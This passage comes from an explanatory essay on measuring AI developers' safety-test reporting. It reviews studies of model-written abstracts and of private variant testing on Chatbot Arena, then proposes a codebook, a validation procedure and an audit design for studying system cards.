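The method can't identify which abstracts a model wrote, or distinguish a scientist who used a model from one who picked up the words models overuse from reading. The estimated minimum share of abstracts written with a model's help was about 5% for Britain and 20% for China, but Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may just be better at removing unnatural words. AI use is permitted with adequate acknowledgement, according to *Delving Into PubMed Records*, but Kobak and colleagues didn't check whether authors had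 declared it, so their estimate covers both declared and undeclared use.

This method would work less well on system cards because there are too few of them. The biomedical study had more than a million abstracts a year. With 50 system cards a year, a phrase that normally appears in 20% of them could easily appear in 10% or 30% by chance, so a gap of 13.5 points would be only marginal evidence of a change. The method would also reveal only a general change across many developers, not whether one of them ran a particular test.

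The third study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to AI testing. It examines Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The study found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. As their outside record, the researchers collected about 5,800 of the site's contests from January to March 2025, noting which models took part and how they identified themselves.

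"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private versions from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Including a separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta's total was 43. The paper describes these figures as very conservative because the sample missed other specialised leaderboards. Some attributions may be wrong, since models can misidentify their developer, but such errors are unlikely to account for most of the 27.

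Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates its ranking even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each had a score with a standard error of 11 points, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

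The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the study shows that the tests took place but not how much Meta gained from them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this, and their count of private versions depends much less on their judgement than their criticism of the leaderboard does. The tests also measured users' preferences, not safety.

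### A study of system cards

The same approach could be applied to safety testing, for example to estimate how often the main developers test new models for a given list of dangers and how many of those tests they report.

To build the sample, researchers would first list every model that each developer released over, say, two years, including minor updates. No single source is likely to have them all. Reuel and colleagues compiled their list from existing trackers, leaderboards and Hugging Face, then added developers they found while searching. For each model, researchers would collect the system card, later addenda, blog posts, research papers and outside evaluators' reports. They would set a closing date and save a copy of every file. Costa also published a list of known systems missing from the sample, which helps keep readers from mistaking a sample for a complete count.

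Each unit would pair one model with one danger, such as "GPT-5, self-harm", so ten models and eight dangers would give 80 units. Counting documents instead would give a developer extra credit for describing the same test in three places.

**Codebook.** Every unit would get one of five codes:

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Result | A document gives a score or specific finding for the named model |
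| Mention | A document states that the developer ran a test but gives no specific result |
| Not run | The developer states that it did not run a test |
| Not applicable | The danger depends on a feature that the model lacks, such as voice |
| Silent | None of the documents contains any of these |

The rules would need examples of difficult cases. For example, OpenAI's footnote about text and vision would count only as a mention, because "no incremental risks" doesn't identify a test or a score. Coders would also record when the developer ran each test, if the developer reports it.

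In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) used a rule that would help here. They recorded attack results with the model attacked, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and how success was judged. If those details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim in words. They also treat a system card as authoritative on the procedure a developer declares, but not as independent evidence of how safe its model is compared with others.

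To validate the machine's coding, two people would independently code a random sample of passages, including some the machine did not flag, without seeing its answers. The study would report the coders' agreement and the machine's sensitivity and specificity for each developer, and correct the counts accordingly. At least one coder should not have helped write the codebook.

The outside record would be the hardest part to arrange. The researchers, not the developer, would draw a random sample of silent units, and an auditor with access to the developer's test logs would check whether a test had taken place. The auditor could report only a yes or no for each unit, which would reveal little about the developer's methods.

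Even a small audit would narrow the estimate considerably. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 40% of units have a published result and the rest have none. From the text alone, the share tested could be anything from 40% to 100%. An auditor checks 60 of the units without published results and finds that the developer tested 36 of them, or 60%. The best estimate is then that developers tested 76% of all units (40% plus 60% of the other 60%) and reported 53% of their tests. Allowing for sampling error, the share tested is between about 68% and 83%.

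The estimate would apply only to developers that agreed to take part, which might well be the most thorough ones. Logs can also be incomplete, so the auditor would need to interview some of the staff who ran the tests. If no developer agreed, court exhibits and evaluators' reports could still raise the minimum estimate by proving that some unreported tests took place.

**Claims.** What the study could conclude would depend on how much of this the researchers managed to do.

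| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Developers published a result for a certain share of units | A complete list of releases and a validated codebook |
| Developers tested at least a certain share of units | The same, plus credible mentions and outside reports of unpublished tests |
| Developers tested about a certain share, and reported about a certain share of their tests | A random audit of silent units |
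| Developers report reassuring results more often than alarming ones | An audit that also covers the results themselves |

The number of results an audit would need to test the last claim depends on how selectively developers report them. A difference as large as the one in the antidepressant trials, where the reporting rates were 97% and 39%, would probably show up with about ten reassuring and ten alarming results. Distinguishing a reporting rate of 80% from one of 60% would take about 80 of each.
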